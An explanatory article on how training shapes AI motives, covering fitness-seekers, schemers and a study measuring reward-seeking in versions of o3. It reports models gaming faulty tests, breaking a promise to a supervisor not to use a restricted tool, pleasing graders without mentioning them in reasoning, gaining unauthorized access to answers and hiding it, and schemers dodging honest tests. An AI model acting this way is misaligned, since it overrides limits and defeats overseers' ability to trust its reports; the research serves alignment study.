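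The motives that developers intend often earn slightly less reward than some others, because rewards have flaws. Suppose a model is trained to write code that passes tests, but 5% of the tests are wrong, and only code that does something the user doesn't want can pass them. A model with the intended motive fails these tests, while a model that will do anything to pass succeeds on all of them. With long enough training, even this small difference could let the motive of passing at any cost overtake the intended one, as in the near-tie between corridors.

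In practice, the intended motive may remain the strongest. Training can end before another motive overtakes it, or the model may never try to exploit a faulty test and so never be rewarded for it. Developers can also reduce the difference in reward between motives by correcting the tests, or by telling the model that any way of passing is acceptable, as in inoculation prompting.

When motives earn equal reward, selection alone doesn't determine which one a model acquires. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add a prior, which covers everything else that makes one motive more likely than another. Pretraining may favour the intended motives if it makes them prominent. A preference for simplicity may favour a single goal that works in every context, while limited computation may favour narrow habits. The large number of goals that could lead to scheming favours schemers, to whatever extent counting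 goals is a legitimate way to judge likelihood.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers instead of schemers. A schemer needs a way to decide when to stop pursuing reward. If training never uses the part of the network that does this, that part may degrade, leaving a model that simply pursues reward.

Varied training should also make mixtures of narrow motives less likely. An AI with such a mixture may have no motive that fits a new kind of task, while a general desire for reward applies immediately. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motives may be enough. Forecasters can only guess at the strength of these effects, so the forecasting model is more useful for organizing a forecast than for producing one.

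Ties also occur within the families. One fitness-seeker might want the total reward for an episode, and another might want only the return that follows its current action. If the only reward comes at the end, these are equal, so training can't distinguish the two models. But the second would have less reason to carry out a long plan to seize control, because it cares only about what its current action will earn.

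Developers also select among models when they test them before release. They could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that wants reward should accept if it believes the offer. A schemer has reason to refuse, because accepting might stop the developers from deploying it. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep training against the misbehaviour they detect, they may be left with schemers or models that want influence in deployment, both of which are harder to detect.

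A reader objected that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection. An advanced system might examine its own motives and change them, which could matter more than how training rewarded its behaviour. Mallen later agreed that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motives. In the same clarification, Mallen pointed out that culture, rather than natural selection, explains many human motives, and expected something similar in AI systems that share memories and keep learning after release.

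Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes one way a model's motives could change after training. A copy of the model might adopt an ambitious goal while working on an ambitious task, then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. Even an accurate forecast of the model's motives at the end of training might then soon be out of date.

### Do frontier models seek reward?

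The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, which is whatever process scores its work.

Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents that describe what the grader wants. Telling the model directly doesn't work well, because it may suspect a test. In one example, the first copy learns that the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another. The second copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style. If the model follows the grader, each copy should favor the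 style it learned that the grader rewards. Setting the grader's preference against the users' helps rule out that the model just copies whatever style the documents mention.

They applied this method to several versions of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions generally followed the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over training.

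In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed would earn reward. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour a great deal. But the 87% rate after learning that the grader rewards task completion was close to its rate before it read any documents, possibly because this version already expected graders to reward finished tasks.

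The researchers also checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three models, each to favour a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified each model's preference. It also detected a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in grading. Beliefs about the grader shifted this model's choices by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. These checks make it unlikely that the o3 results come only from the documents' wording. However, the results cover a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

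Models also sometimes write about graders in their reasoning. In one case, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of their transcripts and acted to please them in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to please a grader without mentioning one, which a developer reading only its reasoning would have missed.

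Other models also provide evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the same study, cites similar reasoning in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and in an evaluation of that model by METR, an independent evaluator. It also cites two Anthropic reports. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, which sometimes affected its behaviour. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than the o3 experiments, because a model can be aware of what a grader rewards and still do something else.

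Anthropic reported that a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted an imperfect solution to avoid suspicion. The model may have done this to protect its reward, but a schemer might do the same. Exploiting a flawed test is also ambiguous, since a model might have learned a narrow trick without any general interest in reward. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misbehaviour in current models as increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, but still somewhat incoherent.

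The table shows what the different hypotheses predict for the o3 experiment and for an honest test that the model believes.

| What the model wants | Does its behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader? | Does it take control of its reward in an honest test? |
|---|---|---|
| What its developers intend | No, if the grader and developers disagree | No |
| Reward | Yes | Yes |
| Influence in deployment | Yes | Probably not |
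| Long-term power (a schemer) | Yes, while good scores serve its plans | Probably not |
| A mixture of narrower things | Only if one of them concerns the grader | Depends on the mixture |

The o3 experiments are strong evidence against the first hypothesis as a full account of those versions' behaviour on the tested tasks. They also count against mixtures of fixed habits alone, such as always finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. A model could also seek reward in programming tasks and have other motives in conversation.

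An honest test could separate some of the remaining hypotheses, but only if the model believes it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) warns that models' reasoning about how developers oversee them can make their behaviour hard to interpret. By the end of o3's reinforcement learning, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI had trouble telling whether the model thought it was in training.
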